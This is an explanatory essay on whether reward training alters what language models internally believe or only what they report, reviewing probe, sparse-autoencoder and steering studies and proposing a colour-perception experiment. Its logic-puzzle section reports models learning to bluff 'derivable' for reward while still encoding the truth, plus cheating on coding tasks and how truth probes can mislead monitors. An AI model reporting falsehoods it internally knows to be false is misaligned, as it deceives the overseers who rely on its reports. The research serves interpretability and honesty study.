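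## Does reward training change what a language model believes, or only what it says?

Reward training changes a model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation, whereas a profit objective in a prompt applies only to that conversation. Before reward training, the model learns to predict text in *pretraining*, so unlike the gold robot, it often encodes distinctions that have never helped it earn reward. Reward training might preserve, remove or distort these distinctions. Here, a model's *belief* means the information in its activations about whether a claim is true, which may differ from what the model says.

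*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) describes three ways training could affect a distinction that the reward makes irrelevant. Training could destroy the distinction, keep it but change how it reaches the answer, or make it weaker or stronger. Researchers had previously compared models before and after training, but they could not tell these outcomes apart because they didn't know exactly which distinctions the new objective had made irrelevant.

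Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the probability of reply y before training and R(y) is its reward, the best possible trained model gives it the probability

π(y) = π₀(y)e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model calls a photographed lump "gold" 60 percent of the time, "brass" 30 percent and "copper" 10 percent, and training pays one point for "gold". With β = 1, the probabilities become about 80, 15 and 5 percent. The model still says "brass" three times as often as "copper", although neither answer earns anything. The formula describes replies and not activations, and real training only approximates it, but it gives a reason to expect that reward will not erase a distinction merely by ignoring it.

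### Learning to bluff

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's claims before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model made each claim after receiving information that was positive, negative or inconclusive. The association between the information and the claims fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which the researchers used to estimate its beliefs, did not deteriorate in the same way. This suggests that the claims changed more than the beliefs, although the multiple-choice answers are also things the model says and may not reflect what it believes.

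Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined the model's internals. They started from a common problem with rewarding models for checking code. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing the tests doesn't prove that it has none, so test-based training will sometimes reward a model for calling a buggy program correct. They studied this problem using logic puzzles, which have exact answers. Each puzzle consists of facts, rules and a goal, and the task is to determine whether the goal follows. For example, if p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. If p4 instead required p6, which is neither a fact nor derivable, p4 would be underivable.

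A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to answer each puzzle "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. It earned 1 point for a valid proof, b for answering "derivable" without one, r for answering "underivable" with a correct list, and nothing if the list was wrong. On an underivable puzzle, the false answer "derivable" therefore always earns b, while "underivable" earns r only if the list is correct. Before reward training, the model got the list right with probability 0.77. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.621, answering truthfully would earn an average of 0.77 × 0.621 ≈ 0.48 points, less than the 0.6 for falsely answering "derivable".

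The training method samples eight answers to each puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of the eight are bluffs, the expected average is 0.51. The bluffs are 0.09 above it and the truthful attempts 0.03 below it, so the next update makes the label "derivable" more likely. In one run with these rewards, the model correctly labelled 99 percent of underivable puzzles before training, 85 percent after 20 steps and 1 percent after 40. Bottman and Oblomkov call such a run collapsed. No run in which pr started above b collapsed.

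With a slightly higher reward for the truth (r = 0.737), a truthful attempt was worth 0.57 points at first, still less than a bluff. Four models became much less truthful, then recovered because training improved their lists until truthful attempts earned more than bluffs. Four others received random rewards for answering "underivable". These rewards had the same average at the start but included no bonus for a correct list, and truthfulness collapsed in all four models.

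### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can use two kinds of probe to test whether a collapsed model still represents which goals are derivable. They train a *refitted probe* on the model's activations after reward training. They train a *frozen probe* on the original model's activations, then apply it unchanged to the reward-trained model.

The two probes can give different results. Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) for every true claim and (−1, 0) for every false one. A probe trained on this layer classifies a claim as true if the first number is above 0. The table shows how the two probes would respond to different changes.

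| What training does | True claim | False claim | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the distinction | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | Right | Right |
| Shifts all claims | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | Ranks them correctly but calls both true | Right |
| Rotates the distinction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Finds no difference | Right |
| Destroys the distinction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Calls both true | Finds no difference |

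A probe refitted after reward training can show that the model still encodes the information, but not that it does so in the same way. A probe fitted before the training and then frozen can detect a shift or rotation in the encoding, but it may fail even when the information is still there.

Bottman and Oblomkov used both on models trained on the simpler of their two sets of puzzles. In ten runs the model had collapsed, and in others it still labelled most underivable puzzles correctly.

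| | Models that stayed or became truthful again | Collapsed models |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe's accuracy | 97.5–99.6% | 97.5–98.8% |
| Chance that the frozen probe scores a derivable puzzle above an underivable one | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Frozen probe's accuracy with its original cutoff | 91–99.6% | 51–72.5% |
| Frozen probe's average score for underivable puzzles (above 0 means "derivable") | −18 to −9 | +2 to +13 |

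The refitted probe shows that reward did not destroy the distinction, and the frozen probe shows that much of it still lies along the original direction. The refitted probe alone could not show this, because according to Bottman and Oblomkov, Nabi (2026) found that the same training method can rotate the direction while a refitted probe stays equally accurate. But the scores for underivable puzzles also shifted, so at the old cutoff the frozen probe classified 55 to 98 percent of them as derivable, as the models now did themselves.

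Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but no longer report it. The surviving ranking supports this, though the shift in scores is ambiguous, as it was when the prospector called more lumps gold. Training may have made the model readier to answer "derivable", or it may have made the model represent every underivable goal as somewhat more derivable. The probe read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Because the original model nearly always answered correctly, the truth and the answer it was about to give almost always matched in the probe's training examples, so the probe may have picked up both.

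The first explanation seems more likely. Before reward training, an update on one puzzle changed the model's tendency to answer "derivable" by nearly the same amount on other puzzles, whether or not their goals were derivable. Training could therefore make the model more likely to give that answer in general without changing what it had worked out about each puzzle. The frozen probe also ranked the puzzles almost perfectly two layers earlier, with scores of 0.99 to 1.00, which fits a disturbance that grows towards the output. Adding "opposite day" prompts to the original probe's training, as Lampinen and colleagues did, would separate the truth from the planned answer more cleanly.

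The evidence is a little weaker on harder puzzles because the probe was only about 90 percent accurate to begin with. In the six collapsed runs on these puzzles, the frozen probe still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one 90 to 95 percent of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov also review similar results from other kinds of training. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers made models worse at admitting ignorance, although a frozen probe could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues found that, in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, a refitted probe for that kind of task still distinguished cheating from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse. So the information may survive in a form that general deception probes miss.

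### Tracking features through training

A probe tests for one fact that a researcher has chosen in advance. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches more broadly with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers work out what it stands for from the text on which it is strongest.

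If they trained a new dictionary for each stage of a model's training, they couldn't easily match the features. Du and colleagues therefore pooled activations from the original model and 12 later versions of it, and trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on all of them. For each feature f, they calculated

Δ_f = ā_f(end) − ā_f(start),

where ā_f is the feature's average strength. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems in a required format.

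The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Most of the features that became stronger concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, new steps and the marks around formulas, though one responded to arithmetic operators. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Steering the original model with the strengthened features produced similar gains, so the training had mainly taught the model to format answers in a way the grader accepted.

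Much longer training did raise the share of correct mathematics answers, counted in any format, from 30 to 40.8 percent. Even then, reward may mostly increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find. After training, a related model correctly answered 29 problems it had previously gotten wrong, but the original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

These results fit the view that reward training changes a model's replies more than how it represents the problem. But they are weak evidence about what happens to beliefs when a reward favors misrepresentation, because this reward favored correct answers. The dictionary also missed about half of the variation in the activations, so other changes could have gone unnoticed. Some features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. The model may have written less about them, or it may have started to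 drop detail it didn't need, which would be a mild form of selection.

### A direction for being on the right track

Reward training seems to have a deeper effect on a model's estimate of how well it is doing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this estimate in Qwen3-8B. They use "value" to mean the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal. This is close to value in reinforcement learning, but not the same as a total of future rewards.

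They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player discovers the rule. In the first new paragraph after that, success is assured once the dash is on the page. Jiang and colleagues calculated

v = average over conversations of (mean activation after the dash − mean activation before it),

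with whatever satisfied the rule in place of the dash. They then measured the value of any passage by how closely its activations pointed along v.

The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so v could partly encode position. It probably encodes more than that, because it also worked on quite different tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations pointed further along v when the model answered "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?" than when it answered "no". The pattern reversed when the question asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so v doesn't just represent agreement. Activations along v also fell just before the model interrupted itself with a word such as "Wait", and they were usually higher for working code than for the same code with its lines scrambled.

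Steering showed that the direction v affects the model's behaviour. Adding v made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would be correct and less likely to go back and correct itself. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting v had the opposite effects, including rambling comments that explained each step. The problems stayed the same, so steering changed the model's confidence without giving it new evidence.

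### A favourite word

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training a preference into the model would move it along the same direction. They trained 50 versions of the model, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit" or "accordion", from short lists. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other and does not reward any particular level of confidence.

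Before training, the word that training would favour had the highest value in the list in 21 percent of trials, roughly the rate expected by chance. After training, it had the highest value in 36.2 percent. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as the values of words that training had not favoured. The models now picked the favoured word 88 percent of the time, so they often picked it even when its value on this axis was not the highest.

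The researchers then gave 20 of the models coding problems and asked them to use their favourite word in the names of functions and variables. The models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. Other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more of each when they had to use it. Steering towards high value had produced the same pattern as the favourite word, which suggests that the word made the models more confident in their code, even though a variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works.

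A less interesting possibility is that the models learned to be brief around the favourite word because it was a complete answer in training. That would also explain why programs with avoided words were longer, since training had made short replies with those words less likely. To find out whether the favourite word had made the models overconfident, researchers could ask them how likely their code was to pass its tests and compare the answers with how often it did pass.

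The increase in value was also largely limited to the model's own replies. In ten of the models, the share of trials in which the favourite word ranked highest rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent in the reply, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when the model read the word in the user's list.

A second direction did respond to the word in the user's list. Jiang and colleagues built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player first succeeded with the next one, written after the player received the +1. They interpret it as a general sense of how good something is. When they steered a word in the list along this direction, the model chose that word in 44.1 percent of trials, up from 37.7 percent. So training can lead a model to attach a preference to a word as soon as it reads it. Similarly, the red circle keeps drawing people's attention after it stops earning them a reward, though it doesn't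 look any redder to them. This experiment also does not show that the model came to believe anything false about grapefruit.

### Reward in an emoji maze

The word "grapefruit" already had a meaning before training, whereas Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to study reward using symbols with as little prior meaning as possible in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained language models to move through a maze made of emoji that have no strong emotional associations. The models earned points for reaching a ruler and lost points for reaching a card index, while receipts marked the ordinary path.

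The researchers extracted one direction from the trained models for moves that led to the reward and another for moves that led to the punishment. The two were nearly opposite, so together they form an axis. When the researchers steered a model towards punishment on tasks unrelated to the maze, it described itself more negatively, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and kept going back over its work. Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. The researchers call the axis a *functional welfare axis*, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the system feels anything.

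The steering also worked on models that had not been trained on the maze, so the axis already existed and reward had connected the maze's outcomes to it. To check whether the emoji themselves caused the effects, the researchers swapped them, so that the card index earned points and the ruler lost them. The effects swapped too, which showed that they came from the reward.

On mathematics and general knowledge questions, activations also pointed further towards reward when the model's answer was right, even among answers given with similar confidence. The axis therefore seems to carry some information about whether an answer is correct, beyond how sure the model sounds.

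An outside replication by davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, suggests that the link forms as a model masters the maze. It measures the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is −1 when they are exactly opposite. In Qwen3-14B, the similarity fell from 0.15 early in training to −0.86 later, and in the smaller Qwen3-4B it reached −0.54. A Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at 0.09. With only one failed run, we can't tell whether the failure or the different kind of model explains the near-zero similarity.

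Reward may not be essential either. Most of the effects persisted when Han and colleagues trained the models on examples instead of with points. Learning to pursue one outcome and avoid another may be enough to make a model use the axis.

### Has value leaked into belief?

We should expect some connection between belief and value. A model is more likely to achieve its goal if it has found the right answer, so an estimate of success should depend on whether the answer is right. The tracking of correctness in the maze study could be an example of this dependence. In a leak, value would affect belief, and something would become more credible to the model because it had earned a reward.

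The favourite-word experiment comes closest to showing that reward training changes what a model believes. Training raised the value of a word, and using that word then changed how the model wrote unrelated code, probably because it made the model more confident. The maze study is weaker evidence. It shows that a single direction is involved in both reward and confidence, but the researchers moved the models along that direction by steering. They did not show that maze training alone left a model overconfident about other tasks.

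Confidence in one's own success is a belief about oneself, but it overlaps with beliefs about the world. A model that becomes surer that its answer of 42 is right also becomes surer that the sum comes to 42. Undue confidence still differs from wishful belief, because it favours whatever answer the model has already given, while wishful belief favours the answer the model wants to be true. Suppose the robot gives one lump a 0.7 probability of being gold and another 0.3. Undue confidence might move these to 0.8 and 0.2, making the robot surer of both verdicts. A desire for gold might instead raise both, to 0.8 and 0.4.

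So value probably influences what a model believes about its own performance. None of these studies shows that reward changed a belief about the outside world to favor the model's goal. The closest evidence is the shift in the frozen probe's scores on the logic puzzles, but a greater tendency to answer "derivable" explains that shift at least as well. The reward also depended on answering "derivable", not on whether the puzzle's goal really was derivable, so the model had nothing to gain from a false internal belief about the puzzle.

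Misplaced confidence can still do harm indirectly, because a confident model rechecks its work less often and so may miss errors it would otherwise have caught. Finding gold could make the robot skip weighing the next lump, for example. Its first impression of that lump would be as accurate as before, but it would correct fewer of its mistakes.

### Reading beliefs after reward training

An operator who trained a truth probe before reward training can't safely keep using it with the same cutoff afterward. On a collapsed model, the probe would suggest that the model believed most underivable goals were derivable. The operator would then blame the model's reasoning, when the fault is more likely in its reports. Refitting the probe solves this for logic puzzles, because a program can supply the right answers, but there may be no answers to train on for the claims that an operator most wants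 to check.

A compromise is to keep the frozen probe's direction and reset only its cutoff, using some questions with known answers. This needs far fewer examples than training a new probe, and makes the probe less likely to start measuring something different. It would have worked well for the collapsed models, because the old direction still largely separated their derivable puzzles from their underivable ones. It would fail if training had rotated the direction, and the questions with known answers would reveal this only if reward had affected them in the same way as the others.

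The logic puzzles and the feature tracking both suggest that reward training disturbs the layers near the output most. An earlier layer may therefore give a more stable reading, if the model has already worked out the answer by that point.

A probe for truth could also partly measure value. If correct answers lie further along a value direction, a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may rely partly on that direction, and anything that raises value would then raise the probe's reading. An operator could check this by training a model to favour the word "grapefruit" and comparing the probe's readings for "a grapefruit is a citrus fruit" and "a grapefruit is a root vegetable" before and after training. If both rose by the same amount, the probe would probably be picking up the preference, and the model's belief about grapefruit need not have changed.

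Even an accurate reading of a model's belief doesn't establish that the model acts on it, as the value-policy dissociation in the grid-world models showed. Steering can also mislead. Pushing a model along a direction that mixes truth with confidence might stop it from checking its work, and an operator could mistake this for a change in what it believes.

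## What experiment would show that an AI system's goals distort its perception?

To test directly for distortion, experimenters would give two copies of a network opposite goals, show them the same things, and check whether their internal errors go in opposite directions. Colour suits this test because experimenters can vary it in small steps and know the right answer at each step.

### Two copies and one row of colours

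An experiment could use colour patches graded from 0 (pure red) to 100 (pure blue). Patches below 50 count as red and patches above 50 as blue, and random speckle makes those near the middle hard to classify. Experimenters would first train a network to give each patch's grade as a number, without favouring either colour. They would then freeze its last layers, called the *reader*, which turn the network's internal state into that number.

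Next, they make two copies of the rest of the network and add new output layers that decide whether to take or leave a patch. The red copy gains a point for taking a red patch, loses a point for taking a blue one, and gets nothing for leaving a patch. The blue copy has the same rules with the colours swapped. Both copies must learn by the same method, because Halvagal and colleagues found that the method alone can change what a network encodes.

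After training, the experimenters measure two boundaries between red and blue for each copy. The boundary in its choices is the grade at which it takes half of the patches. The boundary in its representation is the grade at which the reader outputs 50. They also measure the smallest difference in grade near the middle that the copy's state reliably distinguishes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate each hypothesis.

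| Hypothesis | Boundary in the representation (red copy / blue copy) | Boundary in the choices (red copy / blue copy) | Smallest difference separated near 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 6 |
| Selection | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 3 |
| Distortion | 54 / 46 | 54 / 46 | 6 |
| Report bias | 50 / 50 | 54 / 46 | 6 |

If the red copy's goal distorts its perception, a slightly blue patch of grade 54 puts it into the state that a grade of 50 used to produce. If the goal biases only its report, the reader still gives 54 for that patch, but the red copy is equally likely to take or leave it. A real network might show both effects. If the boundaries were 52 and 48 in the representation and 54 and 46 in the choices, about half of the shift would have arisen before the output layers.

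The representation could also shift to 54 and 46 while the choices stay at 50. The output layers would have adjusted to the shift, so the copies would be using a new code correctly. The shift would mislead anyone who relied on the old reader, but it would not distort the network's own perception.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern for selection. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that a network that has learned to sort things into categories efficiently should have states that change fastest near the boundary, where noise does the most harm. Unless the two categories are equally spread out, sensitivity usually peaks close to the boundary but not exactly on it, so a slightly displaced peak is not a sign of distortion. The experimenters should use equally varied reds and blues, and use the reader, not the peak, to locate the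 boundary.

The input itself can also cause stretching near a boundary. *Categorical perception* is the tendency to separate two things on either side of a category boundary more sharply than two equally different things within a category. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes stretching caused by learning categories from stretching caused by breaks in the input format. Image files store red and blue as separate numbers, which might be equal at exactly grade 50, so the format could cause stretching there. A third copy, rewarded for something unrelated such as the size of the patch, would show how much stretching occurs without any reward for colour.

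### Why the rewards must be swapped

Suppose the experimenters trained only a red copy and found its boundary at 57. They couldn't tell how much of the shift came from its goal, since further training might have moved the boundary anyway. If the blue copy's boundary is at 49, they can separate the two influences:

lean towards the goal = (57 − 49)/2 = 4

shift common to both copies = (57 + 49)/2 − 50 = 3.

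A lean in a single pair of copies could also arise by chance. *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics* (2018) argues that no real choice between two options is perfectly symmetric, and that networks of brain cells would develop individual biases even if one were. The experiment therefore needs more than one pair, each trained from a different starting network. With 20 pairs and a standard deviation of 3 grades between pairs, the average lean would have a standard error of about 0.7 grades, so a true lean of 4 grades would be easy to detect.

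### Matched experience

Agents with different goals visit different places. If the two copies could roam a field of patches, the red copy would spend its time where red is common. Suppose 80 percent of the patches it saw were red, compared with 20 percent for the blue copy. By Bayes' rule, the red copy should then assign a perfectly ambiguous patch a 0.8 probability of being red, and the blue copy should assign it 0.2. Their boundaries would move in opposite directions, as they would if goals distorted perception, even though each copy had only learned what was common in its surroundings.

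The experimenters should therefore fix the sequence of patches in advance and show it to both copies. They should also reveal what each option would have earned. Otherwise a copy that leaves a patch earns nothing whatever the patch's colour, so it learns nothing about that colour. Allchin took a related precaution when he tested his agents. He also fitted probes to data from random play, where an agent's habits could not determine which states came up.

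In a task that involves moving around, one copy could learn from a recording of the other's experience. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried this with pairs of agents that had the same goal. They based the design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled its movements developed adequate vision. Both agents in a pair trained on identical data in the same order, yet the passive agent, which learned from the other's actions, usually played much worse. Across 57 Atari games, the two came to prefer different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

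If the red copy led and the blue copy followed, they could end up different for reasons unrelated to colour. The passive agents seem to have failed mainly because they misjudged actions that were rare in the recordings, and they did better when the active agent acted more randomly. Both copies could instead learn from recordings of a third agent that moves at random, so that neither is in control.

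### Equal costs for the two errors

A copy should take a patch whenever doing so earns points on average. If p is the probability that the patch is red, G is the gain for taking a red patch and L is the loss for taking a blue one, the red copy should take the patch when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(G + L).

With G and L both equal to 1, the copy should take any patch that is more likely red than blue. If G were 3, it should take any patch with more than a 25 percent chance of being red. If a typical speckled patch of grade 55 has a 25 percent chance of being red, the boundary in the copy's choices would move to 55, even though the copy had judged every patch correctly.

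Zhu and Erlich (2021), in *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward*, show that the effects of unequal rewards are hard to interpret. They trained rats to classify tones while varying the rewards for the two answers. The rats shifted their choices towards the answer with the larger reward, but by less than the best strategy required. This could mean they were too confident in what they heard or disliked risk.

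In the colour experiment, the two copies still have different goals when the penalties are equal. A red patch is worth a point to the red copy and nothing to the blue copy, so the red copy does better whenever a patch turns out to be red. But it can't score higher by treating doubtful patches as red.

### How a refitted probe can hide the distortion

The reader stays frozen to avoid the El Greco fallacy of forgetting that a distortion also affects the thing used to measure it. Firestone and Scholl find the fallacy in an experiment that also used reds and blues. People viewed red and violet letters along with blue and violet numbers, and judged the violet letters to be redder than they were. They made these judgements by adjusting the colour of a second copy of the same letter, so a real distortion would have affected both copies and cancelled out.

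A probe can cancel a distortion in much the same way. Let x be a patch's true grade and s the number that encodes it in the network's state. Suppose reward training changes the encoding from s = x to s = x − 4 in the red copy and s = x + 4 in the blue copy.

| | Red copy | Blue copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of a frozen probe | s = 50 | s = 50 |
| Boundary it finds | x = 54 | x = 46 |
| Cutoff of a probe refitted with the true colours | s = 46 | s = 54 |
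| Boundary it finds | x = 50 | x = 50 |

The refitted probes put the boundary in the right place in both copies and could be perfectly accurate, because their cutoffs have adjusted to the distortion. Detecting the distortion therefore requires a standard that was not learned from the distorted states.

This is an inference from how probes work, and none of the published tests used a network with a known distortion. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) provides partial support. It compared a small Qwen3 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Refitted probes separated reasoning questions from factual ones perfectly in both versions, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new separating directions was only about 0.45. Refitting therefore hid a large change, although the change was a rotation and not an error. Vocabulary alone also separated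 the questions almost perfectly, so the probes may have tracked something superficial.

Refitting probes can also create differences, as it did in Jayabahu's game with the secret digit. Across 14 versions of the instructions, the scores of refitted probes varied widely, while a single frozen probe always scored at least 0.875. The refitted probes could confuse the true digit with the required answer.

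The same could happen in the red copy, where "red" and "take" nearly always coincide. The experimenters could separate the two by framing some patches to signal that taking them always loses a point. A probe fitted on trials with and without frames would have to recognise red even in patches that the copy is about to leave.

A frozen probe can fail too. When Jayabahu moved one to a version of his game in which the model had to work out the secret digit, it scored 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Experimenters should therefore report results from both frozen and refitted probes, and check that the frozen probe still works across the whole range. For patches of grade 20, 50 and 80, a downward shift of 4 would give readings of 16, 46 and 76. If the direction had instead turned as far as in Nabi's model, the readings might be 36.5, 50 and 63.5. This narrower spread would show that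 the probe no longer fitted the network.

### An unrewarded part of the picture

Another outside standard could be a part of the picture where the reward never applied. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) did something like this with people in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*. Participants chose the more diagonal of two striped patches. In one condition, every correct choice earned the same amount, and in the other, correct choices earned more when the chosen patch was more diagonal. Before and after this training, participants rotated a striped patch in the middle of the screen to match one shown elsewhere. Training never used the middle, so a distortion confined to the trained places would have affected the match.

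Schaffner and colleagues found selection. After training with the graded payments, people matched diagonal stripes more consistently and nearly horizontal or vertical ones slightly less consistently, but only at the places where they had trained. Neural networks trained on the same choices shifted their precision in the same way. But nobody earned more for less diagonal stripes, so the experiment could not test whether opposite goals produce opposite errors.

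In the colour experiment, the reward could apply only to patches on the left, and the copies could then compare patches on the left and right. This would not work for the many image networks that apply the same weights at every position, because a distortion learned on the left would also appear on the right and cancel out in the comparison.

### Control tasks for the probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check for flexible probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They tried it on probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. In their *control task*, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The model can't have encoded these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

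| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network's success is much weaker evidence about the model because that probe does almost as well with meaningless labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label. A control should match whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows this principle by assigning random labels to positions in a model's chain of reasoning, because a probe could have succeeded just by recognising the position.

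The greatest danger in the colour experiment is that a probe takes its boundary from the labels. The experimenters could test for this by refitting the probe as if the colours changed at 54. If it learns this false boundary as easily as the true one, it can't be used to locate the network's own boundary. Any probe would probably learn both equally easily if the state encodes the grade well, which is another reason to rely on the frozen reader.

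### Steering and a test that can succeed

The reader might pick up information that the copies don't use when they choose. To check, the experimenters can find the direction in which the original network's states changed as patches became bluer, then push the red copy's states four grades along it. If the copy's choices depend on this information, their boundary should move from 54 to 50. The same push would also move the boundary under report bias, so this test can't replace the reader. It can only confirm that the reader measures something the copy uses.

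Pushing a network in any direction may change its behaviour just by disrupting it, so the experimenters also need to test random directions of equal size. In *CogBias* (2026), which tried to reduce cognitive biases in language models, the effects of learned directions were statistically indistinguishable from those of random ones in all eight comparisons. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a large difference in other models and behaviours, with an average effect of 0.124 for learned directions and 0.001 for random ones.

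Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that equal size is only a minimum requirement. A network can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so they adjusted each push until it disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. A direction meant to reduce sycophancy then outperformed all 320 random directions. They also built 320 directions from the same examples as the original, after randomly reversing some of those examples, and four of these beat it. Those four still pointed largely the same way as the original, so they were poor examples of meaningless directions. It would be best for the colour experiment to use both kinds of comparison and report how closely each direction resembles the real one.

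Luo and colleagues also note that a negative result means little until someone has shown that the test can be passed. This matters here because theory predicts no distortion when the two errors carry the same penalty and every layer can adapt. The experimenters should therefore create a case in which distortion increases the total gain. They could freeze output layers that take a patch only when red is more likely than blue, then raise the gain for taking the preferred colour from 1 to 3. Only the earlier layers could adapt, and the copies would gain the most if their boundaries moved to about 55 and 45. If the reader missed that shift, its failure to find one in the main experiment would not be evidence that there was none.

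### Where perception ends in a network

Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to perception, because no layer of a network is marked as the point where it ends. *Categorical Perception* (2020) found stretching near category boundaries in every hidden layer, so the presence of this stretching can't identify that point.

One workable criterion for counting a layer as part of perception is whether other tasks can use it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal separate the layers that encode a stimulus from the final layer that decides its category. Schaffner and colleagues tested a similar division by freezing the encoding layer of networks trained for accuracy and retraining the later layers for graded rewards. However complex the later layers were, these networks earned less reward than a network that was free to change its encoding, so the lost precision was already missing before the decision.

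Retraining the later layers would be a poor test for distortion, because they could learn to correct a shift, as a refitted probe could. A better test would run a patch through the red copy up to one layer, then pass the copy's state at that layer to the remaining layers of the original network. Repeating this for each layer would show where the resulting number first becomes too red.

The other criterion is that a perceptual layer should not yet contain the planned response. The experimenters could randomly vary which of two buttons means "take" and show the assignment with a small mark beside each patch. A linear probe could then read the planned button only after the network had combined its decision with the mark. Perceptual layers would have to come before that point, but a decision to take the patch might already have formed a few layers earlier.

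Jayabahu's results suggest that this can work, since probes that failed to distinguish the truth from the required answer in late layers often identified the truth correctly in earlier ones. But the change began at different depths in different models and was not always steady, so experimenters should plot the results for every layer instead of choosing one.

Suppose the copies have 12 layers and the planned button first becomes readable in layer 10. A shift that appeared in layer 4 and affected the original network's number would be good evidence of distorted perception. A shift that appeared only in layer 11 would count as a change in the response. A shift that appeared in layer 9 would be ambiguous, and the experimenters could say only that the goal had changed the network's estimate of the colour shortly before it acted.
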